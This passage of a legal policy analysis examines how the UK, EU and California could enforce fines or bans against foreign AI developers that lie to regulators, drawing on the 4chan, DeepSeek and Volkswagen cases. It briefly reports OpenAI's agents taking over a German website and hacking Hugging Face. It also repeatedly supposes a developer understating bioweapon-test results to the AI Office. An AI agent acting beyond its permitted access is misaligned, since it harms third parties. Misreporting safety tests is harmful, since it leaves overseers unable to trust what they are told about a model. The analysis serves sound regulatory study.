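Ofcom imposed much larger fines in March 2026, totalling £520,000. Of this, £450,000 was for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for not explaining to users how the site protected them from it (City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*). Ofcom also threatened £500 a day from April until the start of June if 4chan did not introduce age checks (Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*). 4chan's side replied with a picture of a hamster, and Byrne sent another when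 Ofcom sent payment details again in July (Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*).

In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington and asked for a permanent order against enforcement of the Online Safety Act in the United States. On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because Ofcom has sovereign immunity, which protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits in American courts (Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

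Some of the judge's remarks still favored 4chan. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Contreras's observation that Ofcom would probably have to collect in the United States, because the forums say they have no presence abroad. The judge added that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks were not needed to decide the case, so they aren't binding, but they are consistent with the older cases on the penal rule.

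In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, it would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne calls this an admission of defeat, although Dawes was referring only to cases where foreign courts obstruct Ofcom. Ofcom has no obvious way to overcome such obstruction.

Dawes also said that companies had paid two of the eleven fines imposed under the Online Safety Act since March 2025, according to a political blog's account of the hearing, reproduced in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were still running unchanged. This is a much worse record than the Commission's, but eleven fines is a small sample, and some were imposed on sites that could easily do without British visitors.

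A provider that hasn't paid its fine may still change its behaviour. The four sites that blocked British visitors no longer expose most of them to the content that worried Ofcom. In September 2026 a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring an information request.

Meta, X and TikTok went to a British court to challenge Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content. The court ruled that they had not shown the demands to be disproportionately burdensome (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). All three have staff and advertising revenue in Britain, so they could not easily have ignored Ofcom as 4chan did.

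Open defiance may also be rarer than the publicity suggests. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all Byrne's clients, refused. But Byrne is a campaigner and doesn't know how all the other platforms responded. The count also includes only open refusals, and Ofcom is no better off when a site stays silent and doesn't pay.

### How far AI developers resemble them

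Clearview and 4chan could refuse to pay because neither needed anything from the country that fined it. Clearview earns its money from American police forces and federal agencies. 4chan expects Britain may block it, and Byrne says it has already accepted that outcome. Both also keep their assets in a country whose courts are unlikely to enforce the fines.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share only the last of these advantages. They sell to European consumers and businesses and have subsidiaries in Ireland. If they disputed a fine, they would probably appeal and, in the meantime, pay it or provide a guarantee, as Google and X did. The closest match to 4chan would be a developer that publishes its model's weights for free, has no European office and earns little or nothing in Europe, so losing European visitors to its website might barely affect it.

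There is another reason to expect that few companies that owe a false-information penalty will follow Clearview in refusing to pay. Clearview mostly didn't answer regulators, and 4chan openly refused to answer them. A company that deceives a regulator usually wants something from it, as Facebook and General Electric wanted approval for their mergers. A developer that sends the AI Office false test results presumably wants to keep selling its model in the EU, and refusing to pay would put that at risk.

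This reasoning doesn't apply to California's ban on false public statements. A developer that has never dealt with the state can break that law with a safety report published on its own website for customers elsewhere. If the developer has no property or paying customers in the United States, it could ignore a $1 million judgment about as easily as 4chan has ignored Ofcom.

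## Market bans, intermediaries and the liability of executives

A state that cannot collect a fine abroad can still act at home without the help of a foreign court. It can keep the developer's product off its market, order local companies to stop serving the developer, or charge an executive who may later enter the country. But some of these measures also hurt people in that state, so the developer may doubt that the state will use them.

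### Taking a model off the EU market

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its basic duties, such as documenting the model or appointing a representative. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but by analogy a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the model away from customers who already have it.

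Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced, but withdrawing a model from the market, the harshest measure, only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond.

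Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores a request faces the same maximum fine as one that gives a false answer, in addition to any fine for a false answer. For a developer with money in Dublin, this makes the request close to an order. A developer that already ignores the Commission's fines could ignore the request too and receive another fine. Article 93 does not let the Commission order an app store or internet provider to block access to the model.

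On 11 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and hacked Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The AFP report in El Financiero, *La Comisión Europea exige a los proveedores de IA mayor control*, includes his warning that providers should get their models under control, but not the remark about recalls.

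That remark described the Commission's powers without announcing a plan to use them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing their replies. In any case, a withdrawal would not affect a model that the developer has not released.

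### Whether a false answer would be enough

The wording of Article 93 doesn't rule out a withdrawal based on a false answer alone. The recital, as published by Mishcon de Reya, describes withdrawal as a way to enforce providers' obligations, which include answering the Commission correctly. But EU law requires the Commission to choose the mildest measure that works. If a developer gave a false release date, a fine and a corrected date would normally be enough, and a court would probably annul a withdrawal order.

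The case for a ban is stronger when the lie hid a danger. Suppose the developer whose model gave useful help on 36 of 400 questions about biological weapons had told the Commission the number was 6. The Commission could use the discrepancy to justify an evaluation of the model. If the evaluation confirmed the higher figure, the Commission could ask the developer to make its safety filter compulsory for business customers. Withdrawing the model from the market would be justified if the filter didn't work or the developer refused to require it.

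A developer that lied repeatedly, or interfered with the evaluation, would be in the weakest position. The Commission could argue that it had no reliable way to find out whether the model was safe, and that the model should stay off the market until it had one.

The European Commission may be able to act faster, because its procedural rules provide for urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before proceedings open. These measures require only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified on the evidence so far. A false answer could count as the infringement, and the danger it concealed could make the case urgent.

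A provider would have a decent argument against such an order. The AI Act required the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its fining procedure, and a power to ban a product before proceedings begin is hard to describe as either. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures.

### What a ban would cost Europe

A ban can cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €2 billion and earns a fifth of it, €400 million, in the EU. The maximum fine for a false answer would be €60 million. A complete EU ban would cost the developer that much in lost sales in about eight weeks, and customers who had moved to a competitor might not return.

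A ban would also burden those customers. A hospital or software company that had built products on the model would have to replace it, test the replacement and perhaps explain the interruption to its own customers. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk. He suggests they design software so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and try out a second provider or a model they host themselves.

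If many companies followed this advice, a ban would harm Europe less and the Commission's threat would be more credible. The threat is weakest when customers, possibly including public authorities, depend on one model for something its competitors cannot do. El Financiero reports that the day before Regnier spoke of recalls, the EU's cybersecurity agency obtained access to Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos 5, after months of talks. A Commission that wanted the model for its own cyber defence would have a reason not to drive its developer away.

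Smaller measures are more believable threats. The Commission could ask a developer to delay its next model in the EU, stop accepting new business customers or switch off one dangerous function. Existing users would lose little, but the developer would lose new customers to its competitors.

SB 53 gives California no equivalent power. The state's attorney general could seek an injunction under other laws, but he would have to persuade a judge to stop sales of a model that much of the state's technology industry uses.

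### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within three days of first requesting information about it. The Garante acted under privacy law, but a case under Article 91 also begins with a request for information.

The Garante wrote to two DeepSeek companies on 28 January 2025. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU privacy law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked for registered users and DeepSeek was limiting new registrations only because of what it called large-scale attacks. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) concludes that the companies unquestionably offered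 the service in Italy, and orders them to stop processing the data of people there.

According to the Garante's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the authority issued the order after receiving a reply it found entirely unsatisfactory. A poor answer can therefore lead quickly to a block, but the Garante also relied on its findings that DeepSeek had no EU representative, published its privacy policy only in English, and stored users' data in China without the required safeguards.

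Italy's block on DeepSeek had limited effect. DeepSeek had removed the app before the Garante issued the order, so the regulator's first letter may have achieved more than the ban. The Garante addressed the order to two companies in China and did not require Italian internet providers to do anything. The service remained partly accessible, according to CADE's *Italy blocks DeepSeek chatbot over privacy concerns*. The Garante warned of criminal penalties and fines for disobedience, but would have had to enforce them against the same two companies.

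Although DeepSeek had no office in Italy, it offered binding commitments to improve its warnings when the country's competition authority later investigated whether it warned users clearly enough about invented answers. The authority then closed the case.

An earlier Italian order worked better because the developer cooperated. In March 2023 the Garante told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after changing its privacy information and adding an age check. Many users seem to have found a way round the block within days. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. They first found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing the block rose. They later found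 that the effect varied with the programmers' experience.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

OpenAI could block ChatGPT in Italy because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Garante's order, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. The datenschutz notizen article *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* cites this openness as one reason DeepSeek was a strong competitor.

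Even if DeepSeek did everything the Commission requested under Article 93, it could not recall copies of its models' weights that people had already downloaded. A developer cannot disable a copy that someone in Milan has saved, and usually does not know who has one. A website that hosts the files can delete them, but users can upload them again elsewhere. The full version of R1 needs a powerful server, but the smaller models that DeepSeek released with it can run offline on an ordinary computer.

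This hardly matters for privacy, but it matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities. A company that runs R1 on its own server sends no data to China, which avoids the problem that worried the Garante most. But a user with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If a developer lied about its tests and then published the weights, the Commission might discover the lie only when a recall was no longer possible.

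The Commission could still ask the developer to withhold its next model, and it could warn European companies about the current one. A developer that earns nothing in Europe would lose little by refusing. European start-ups that had built on the free model would lose more if they had to abandon it, and they could reasonably complain that they were being punished for the developer's lie.

### Orders to app stores, banks and internet providers

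A developer with no assets in a country may depend on companies that have plenty there. Apple, Visa and the large telecoms companies have little reason to defy a court in London to protect a foreign chatbot. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can seek two kinds of court order against such companies, even if they have done nothing wrong themselves.

A service restriction order applies to companies that help a service operate, such as payment firms, advertising networks and search engines. An access restriction order applies to companies that people use to reach the service, such as internet providers and app stores. Ofcom can request an access order only if a service order has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

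Suppose an American company runs a chatbot that searches the web, which brings it under the Act as a search service. It tells Ofcom that its filters stop children from finding instructions for suicide, but its own tests show that the filters usually fail. Ofcom fines the company and orders it to fix the filters, but the company neither pays the fine nor fixes them. Ofcom then asks the High Court to make a payment firm stop processing British subscriptions. Ofcom has to identify the firm, show that the breach is continuing and explain what it wants the firm to do. The court must be satisfied that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. In urgent cases, it can make an interim order before Ofcom has fully proved the breach.

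The Act requires accurate answers to Ofcom's demands, so a false answer can be grounds for an application. The breach must be continuing, and in the OnlyFans case, under an earlier law, Ofcom treated a wrong answer as a breach that lasted until the company corrected it. But the harm test would exclude many lies, almost certainly including a false revenue figure, though a false answer about a suicide filter could meet it.

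Each kind of order leaves something running:

| Who receives the order | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firm | Subscriptions from the fining state | Free use, and payment by other means |
| App store | New downloads and updates | The website, and apps already installed |
| Cloud host | The copy of the model on that host's servers | Copies on servers elsewhere |
| Internet provider | Ordinary access to the website | Access through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country |

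Internet blocks are technically easy to impose. British providers have carried them out since 2011, when the High Court ordered BT to block a piracy site called Newzbin2. But users can easily avoid them. When age checks under the Online Safety Act began in July 2025, Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups from Britain had risen by more than 1,400%. Blocks can also cut off unrelated websites, as happened in 2025 when Spanish providers blocked internet addresses that those websites shared with football pirates.

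An order to a payment firm cuts off the developer's local income directly and usually does the least harm to the fining state's own users, who can often keep the free version. It has no effect on a developer with no local income. An internet block also reaches free services, so it is the obvious measure against a site like 4chan, which does not expect British money. Blocking 4chan would harm few people in Britain, but a government that blocked a chatbot used by a third of its voters would quickly face complaints.

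The AI Act does not provide for orders requiring internet companies to restrict access to general-purpose models. For AI systems, EU product-safety law lets national authorities order such companies to restrict access to a website or app, but only if there is a serious risk and no other effective way to eliminate it. Other authorities have had to ask companies to remove apps. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, after DeepSeek did not comply with her request to remove it. Apple and Google had to review the report, but they could decide whether to remove the app.

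### Directors and managers

Executives are harder to put out of a regulator's reach than company funds, which can be moved to a shell company, and they may travel to countries where a penalty can be enforced. After fining Clearview AI, which has paid none of its EU fines, the Dutch data protection authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* quotes the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that directors are liable if they know about the violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so.

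This test would fit a false safety report well. An executive would meet every part of it by learning that a reply to the AI Office is wrong and letting it stand despite being able to correct it. But a Dutch fine on an American director would be as hard to collect in New York as a fine on the company, and the authorities cannot arrest someone for an unpaid administrative fine as they can on a criminal charge.

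In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Austria's data protection act makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. That maximum is just long enough for a European arrest warrant, so a manager who travelled to another EU country could in principle be detained there on Austria's behalf. It is probably too short for extradition from the United States, because extradition treaties usually require an offence punishable by more than a year in both countries. Prosecutors can also decline to investigate the complaint.

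Article 101 and SB 53 penalise the developer for a false answer, not its executives. Under the Online Safety Act, by contrast, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for its answer. That manager can go to prison for up to two years if the company knowingly or recklessly gives an answer that is false in a material respect and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this.

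### Volkswagen

The Volkswagen case shows what a country can do to a foreign company that lies to its regulators, when the company has a large local business and its managers travel. The German carmaker sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only while they ran. After university researchers measured much higher emissions on the road in 2014, Volkswagen staff gave American regulators false technical explanations for more than a year.

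Volkswagen finally admitted to the software in September 2015, under the threat of losing access to the market. Carmakers need approval for each year's models, and the regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained the results. The Commission lacks this advantage, because a provider can put a new general-purpose model on the EU market without approval. The Commission would have to take away a model that customers were already using.

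In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about 2% of its worldwide revenue. A separate settlement of up to $14.7 billion went mainly to buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. The United States could collect this money without a German court because Volkswagen had a factory in Tennessee and hundreds of dealers, and intended to keep selling cars there. These sums also covered the pollution and the fraud on customers, so they are a poor guide to the penalty for a false statement alone.

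Oliver Schmidt had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan. In August 2015 he flew from Germany to meet a Californian official and concealed the software. American agents arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017, on his way home from a holiday. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine. He later transferred to a German prison and was free by early 2021.

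His superiors were safer in Germany, because its constitution does not allow the government to extradite its citizens to the United States. American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, in 2018, along with several other managers in Germany. Winterkorn eventually went on trial in Germany, but the proceedings stopped because of his health. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four other former managers and engineers, sentencing two to prison and giving the others suspended sentences.

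Charging an individual is the easiest of these threats to carry out because it takes no product away from users in the fining state. The harms come later and are less visible. Executives may stop visiting, engineers may refuse to meet regulators in person, and a developer may close its local office, which leaves the fining state with less to seize. Prosecutors also have to prove what a particular person knew, whereas the Commission could fine General Electric for negligence without establishing that.

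The person authorities can prove a case against may not be the one who decided to lie. Schmidt told the judge that he had followed a script that managers above him and a company lawyer had approved. A reply to the AI Office is signed electronically, more likely by a compliance officer than by the chief executive.

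## Home governments as shields and as second enforcers

Germany would not extradite Volkswagen's managers to the United States, but a German court convicted four of them. A developer's home country can likewise protect it from a foreign penalty, punish it for the same lie, or do both. For the large American developers, these roles are currently split between the federal government, which threatens to retaliate against EU fines on American technology companies, and California, which has a law that might cover a false statement made to the EU.

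### Tariffs in response to fines

The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines*, a memorandum President Trump sent to his economic officials in February 2025, sets a policy of responding with tariffs when a foreign government's fines on American companies are discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer money abroad. Trump's stated reasons are that foreign governments take revenue that should benefit Americans, regulate American companies more strictly than their own, and expose American companies' sensitive information to regulators who may be hostile.

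The memorandum doesn't mention the AI Act, but it requires officials to consider whether a foreign measure could make a company jeopardise its intellectual property. A developer could use that provision to complain about a demand for its model's weights. The memorandum also directs the US Trade Representative to set up a process for companies to report foreign practices that harm them, so a developer fined over a false answer could give its own account directly to the US government.

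Trump has repeatedly threatened to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries whose practices are "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". He did so in September 2025, after the European Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). The Trade Representative's office later named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States, including the French AI developer Mistral (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

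On 24 July 2026, a day after the Commission fined Google another €890 million, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU budget (Feng (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*).

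The investigation does not appear to have formally opened by early December. In November the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU (Euronews, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included*, 2026), but USTR (2026) based them on excess manufacturing capacity, not on fines.

Such threats can work. Canada cancelled its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The Commission has been more resistant. It reportedly delayed its September 2025 fine on Google by a few days because its own trade commissioner objected, but then imposed it. It fined X that December and Google again the following July. However, nobody outside the Commission can know how many fines it has dropped or reduced to avoid a trade dispute.

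The EU has much more at stake in trade than in any fine for a false answer. It exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point would add about €5.3 billion a year in duties if trade stayed the same. That is almost 90 times the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €2 billion. American importers would pay the duties, but European exporters would lose sales. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom Feng interviewed, points out that many of those exporters have nothing to do with technology.

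In August 2025 the European Commission rejected the accusation that EU rules single out American companies, according to Reuters' *EU rejects Trump's claim of unfair digital rules targeting US tech*. Cook and Chan report that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, and that the Commission did not expect the court case over X to affect tariff talks. The EU could also retaliate under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows tariffs and limits on foreign services when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policy.

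The EU could more easily defend a fine for a false answer than one for how Google ranks search results, because the United States also punishes companies that lie to its regulators. But most of the leading developers that sell in Europe are American, so most of the fines would probably fall on American companies even if the Commission treated all developers alike. Fining the French developer Mistral for the same offence would help show that the Commission was being fair.

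### Visa bans and the case over X

The United States has also penalised people involved in EU technology policy. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, who had helped create and enforce the Digital Services Act as an EU commissioner. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of pressuring American platforms to censor Americans. The European Commission condemned the bans and said it would defend its right to make its own rules.

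A bill before Congress would put similar bans into law. According to Congress Docket's *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025*, it would bar foreigners from entering or staying in the United States if they were involved in conduct that would have violated the First Amendment had it happened there. The bill left committee in April 2026 and appears to have gone no further. An EU official who fined a developer for lying about test results should fall outside it, because the First Amendment gives nobody a right to deceive a regulator. But the State Department barred Breton without the bill, so an official who regularly meets developers in San Francisco might still worry about losing a visa.

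The U.S. Justice Department's application to support X in the EU's General Court could affect the AI Act more directly. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the department objects to how the Commission decided who was the "provider" of X. The Commission had held several companies liable together and based the fine on the turnover of everything Elon Musk controlled. The department argues this ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders.

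The AI Act also penalises "providers", though it defines the word differently. If the General Court sided with the United States, an American developer could cite the ruling to argue that its Irish subsidiary is not part of the provider and doesn't owe the parent's fine.

### Bills against foreign penalties

The penal rule already stops most American courts from enforcing a foreign regulator's fine. Several bills would add protections against what their sponsors call foreign censorship.

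Wyoming's GRANITE Act was the first. It passed the state House 46 to 12 in February 2026, but the Senate did not take it up on the floor (Wyoming Legislature, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026). It would have let Wyoming residents sue foreign governments for damages that could reach $1 million or more per violation. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, who co-wrote the bill, explains in *The Diet GRANITE Act* (2026) that supporters have since removed this right to sue to win over doubtful legislators. R Street's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* had questioned whether a state legislature was the right place for such a law.

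The new version is the Wyoming Legislature's *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026), a working draft for 2027. It would stop the state's courts and officials from helping to enforce foreign fines, penalties and subpoenas, including those of supranational bodies such as the Commission. But it applies only where expression that the US or Wyoming constitution protects is a "substantial factor" in the liability. The legislature's staff warn that individual employees may struggle to decide when this condition is met.

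Representative Michael Rulli introduced a federal GRANITE Act in August 2026 that would bar all American courts from enforcing a fine, order or demand under a "foreign censorship law". Byrne (2026), in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*, quotes a definition of the term, which includes laws compelling disclosure that would "reasonably chill" expression. Representative Warren Davidson's HOMEFRONT Act, introduced in September, would bar courts and agencies from enforcing foreign censorship laws inconsistent with the First Amendment. Rep. Warren Davidson's office (2026) says foreign regulators use fines and legal threats to make American companies censor protected speech.

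The Wyoming draft would probably not protect a developer that the Commission fined for reporting 6 harmful answers instead of 36 in a biological weapons test. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but most of the justices distinguished that law from laws against lying to government officials.

The federal GRANITE Act is less clear, because its definition depends on the foreign law rather than on what the company did. A developer could argue that the AI Act chills expression by demanding details of how a model answers questions. If a court agreed, the fine would be unenforceable even though the developer had lied. But according to R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, the disclosure rule would also have to conflict with the First Amendment if it applied in the United States. That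 would be hard to show for a regulator's questions about safety tests.

| American measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memorandum on foreign fines | Administration policy since February 2025 |
| Section 301 investigation of EU technology fines | Trump announced it in July 2026; no sign of a formal opening |
| Visa bans on five Europeans | Apparently still in place |
| No Censors on our Shores Act | Out of House committee since April 2026 |
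| Wyoming GRANITE Act | Failed in March 2026; narrower draft under study for 2027 |
| Federal GRANITE Act | Before the House since August 2026 |
| HOMEFRONT Act | Before the House since September 2026 |

The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Congress passed a similar law in 2010, the SPEECH Act, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. In April 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill against enforcing certain Russian judgments connected to sanctions (Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Protecting Americans from Russian Litigation Act*).

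These bills would matter more for lawsuits and evidence than for collecting fines, because no American statute can protect money in a Dublin bank. 4chan lost its case against Ofcom because of sovereign immunity, which both federal bills would remove for such claims. The bans on official cooperation could also make it harder for the Commission to obtain documents in the United States.

### China's limits on handing over data

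A Chinese developer may be unable to give the Commission a complete answer without breaking Chinese law. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, companies in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without government approval. The Chinese term for law enforcement usually includes administrative regulators, so the article probably covers requests from the Commission. A company that violates the article can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about €650,000) and lose its business licence.

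The Chinese government treats data in China as a matter of sovereignty. A foreign authority that wants such data is supposed to ask the Chinese state, which decides under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. The EU would find it hard to object to this principle, because its own data protection law restricts giving personal data to foreign authorities without an international agreement. Since 1996, the EU has also forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

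In practice, the Commission still expects an answer from companies that say foreign law forbids one. In April 2024 its inspectors searched the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails held on servers in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over would break Chinese law. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, partly because companies could otherwise use foreign law to escape EU investigations. The ruling was interim. Nuctech also had EU offices that the Commission could search, whereas DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU in 2025.

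Suppose the Commission asks a developer in Hangzhou for every run of a biological weapons test, and the Chinese government approves the release of only half. The developer should tell the Commission what is missing. The Commission could still fine it for an incomplete answer, but the developer would not have lied, as it would have if it had presented half the runs as the full set.

The maximum EU fine, at least €15 million, is far higher than the Chinese one. But China can collect its fine in full and close the developer's business, while the Commission may be unable to collect anything. A developer based in China would therefore probably obey the Chinese government. The conflict is less serious for a model whose weights are public, since the Commission can download and test it without asking the developer for anything.

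China's Commerce Ministry also issued rules in January 2021 against foreign laws that reach too far beyond their own territory. A Chinese company must report a foreign measure that unjustifiably restricts its normal business with a third country, and the ministry can then forbid the company to comply. The rules were a response to measures such as American sanctions that punish Chinese companies for trading with Iran. They fit the AI Act poorly, because the Act regulates what a developer sells in the EU and involves no third country.

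China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, is potentially broader. It allows countermeasures against people who help carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue. A fine under rules that apply to every provider is hard to call discriminatory, but Chinese authorities would decide that. A German bank with a Shanghai branch might worry about the law if a court ordered the bank to hand over a Chinese developer's deposit.

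The threat of losing access to a valuable market can change China's position. For years Chinese restrictions kept American inspectors from examining the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American stock exchanges if the inspectors were still denied access. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and by December the American audit regulator reported that it had full access. The EU would have less leverage over a developer that gives its models away and earns little in Europe.

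### Lying to Brussels from San Francisco

California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not specify to whom the statement must be made. A Californian developer that told the AI Office its model had helped on 6 questions, when it had helped on 36, might therefore break California law as well as EU law. No court appears to have considered this reading, and a court could easily reject it.

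The text of SB 53 seems to favour an attorney general who applies its ban on false statements to those made to foreign regulators. The act forbids a frontier developer to "make" a false statement, without naming a recipient, while its reporting duties specify who must receive each document. A court could infer that the legislature meant the ban to cover statements made to anyone. The developer would reply that the reporting duties serve the Californian public and state officials, and that the ban has the same purpose. A judge who found it odd for California to regulate statements made to officials in Brussels could accept this narrower reading.

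The presumption that California's laws stop at its borders may be less of an obstacle than it looks. In *Sullivan v. Oracle*, the California Supreme Court would not apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to overtime that Oracle had not paid some travelling instructors for work in other states. Oracle had decided in California not to pay, but the unlawful act was the failure to pay, and nothing showed that it had happened in California. Under SB 53, the unlawful act is making the false statement, so if employees in San Francisco write, sign and send it, most of the act takes place in California.

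*Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999) supports this argument. In that case, the same court let investors outside California sue under a state law against manipulating share prices, because the alleged manipulation had taken place in California. The attorney general could argue that the AI Office, like those investors, was outside the state when it was deceived by conduct in California. The argument would be much weaker if the San Francisco office sent the correct figure to an Irish subsidiary and someone in Dublin changed it.

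Whether the ban applies also depends on the subject of the lie. It would cover a false answer about a biological weapons test, but usually not one about copyright or a model's release date. A developer might also argue that California was interfering with American foreign policy by helping the EU while Washington opposed EU fines. California could reply that it was enforcing its own law and taking no position on the AI Act.

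Proof would probably be the biggest problem. The attorney general does not normally see what a developer tells the Commission. He could demand the developer's copy, but he would need a reason to look for it, perhaps a report from an employee. Once he had the reply, he would be better placed than the Commission to prove it false, because the test records and the people who ran the tests are likely to be in California, where a court can compel them to give evidence.

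In many cases he wouldn't need this theory. A developer that reports a test result of 6 to the AI Office will probably publish the same number in its safety report, and he can sue over the report. If it publishes 6 but reports 36 to the AI Office, its honest answer to the office is evidence that it deceived the public. The theory matters mainly when a developer has said nothing in public about the test. Even then, SB 53 allows a penalty of only $1 million, and only for a large developer.

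### Why federal criminal law would rarely apply

The main federal law against lying to the government, section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, carries up to five years in prison. It covers false statements in matters within the jurisdiction of the federal government's three branches. That does not include a European Commission investigation, so lying to the Commission's AI Office would not normally be a crime under this section. A developer could still violate it by knowingly giving the same false result to a federal agency that was examining the model.

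Federal fraud law can protect a foreign government, but only its money or property. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of men who smuggled alcohol into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes. The defendants argued that American courts do not enforce foreign tax laws. The Court answered that the United States was punishing a fraud committed on its own soil, not collecting Canada's taxes.

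A home state can punish a lie to a foreign regulator in the same way without breaking the penal rule, because it is enforcing its own law. But *Pasquantino* would seldom support a prosecution for a false safety answer. A developer that lies to the AI Office usually wants to keep selling its model, and in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) the Supreme Court held that a licence is not property while the regulator still holds it. A lie that only keeps a regulator from acting would be at least as hard to treat as a theft of property.

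### The Vale case and investor law

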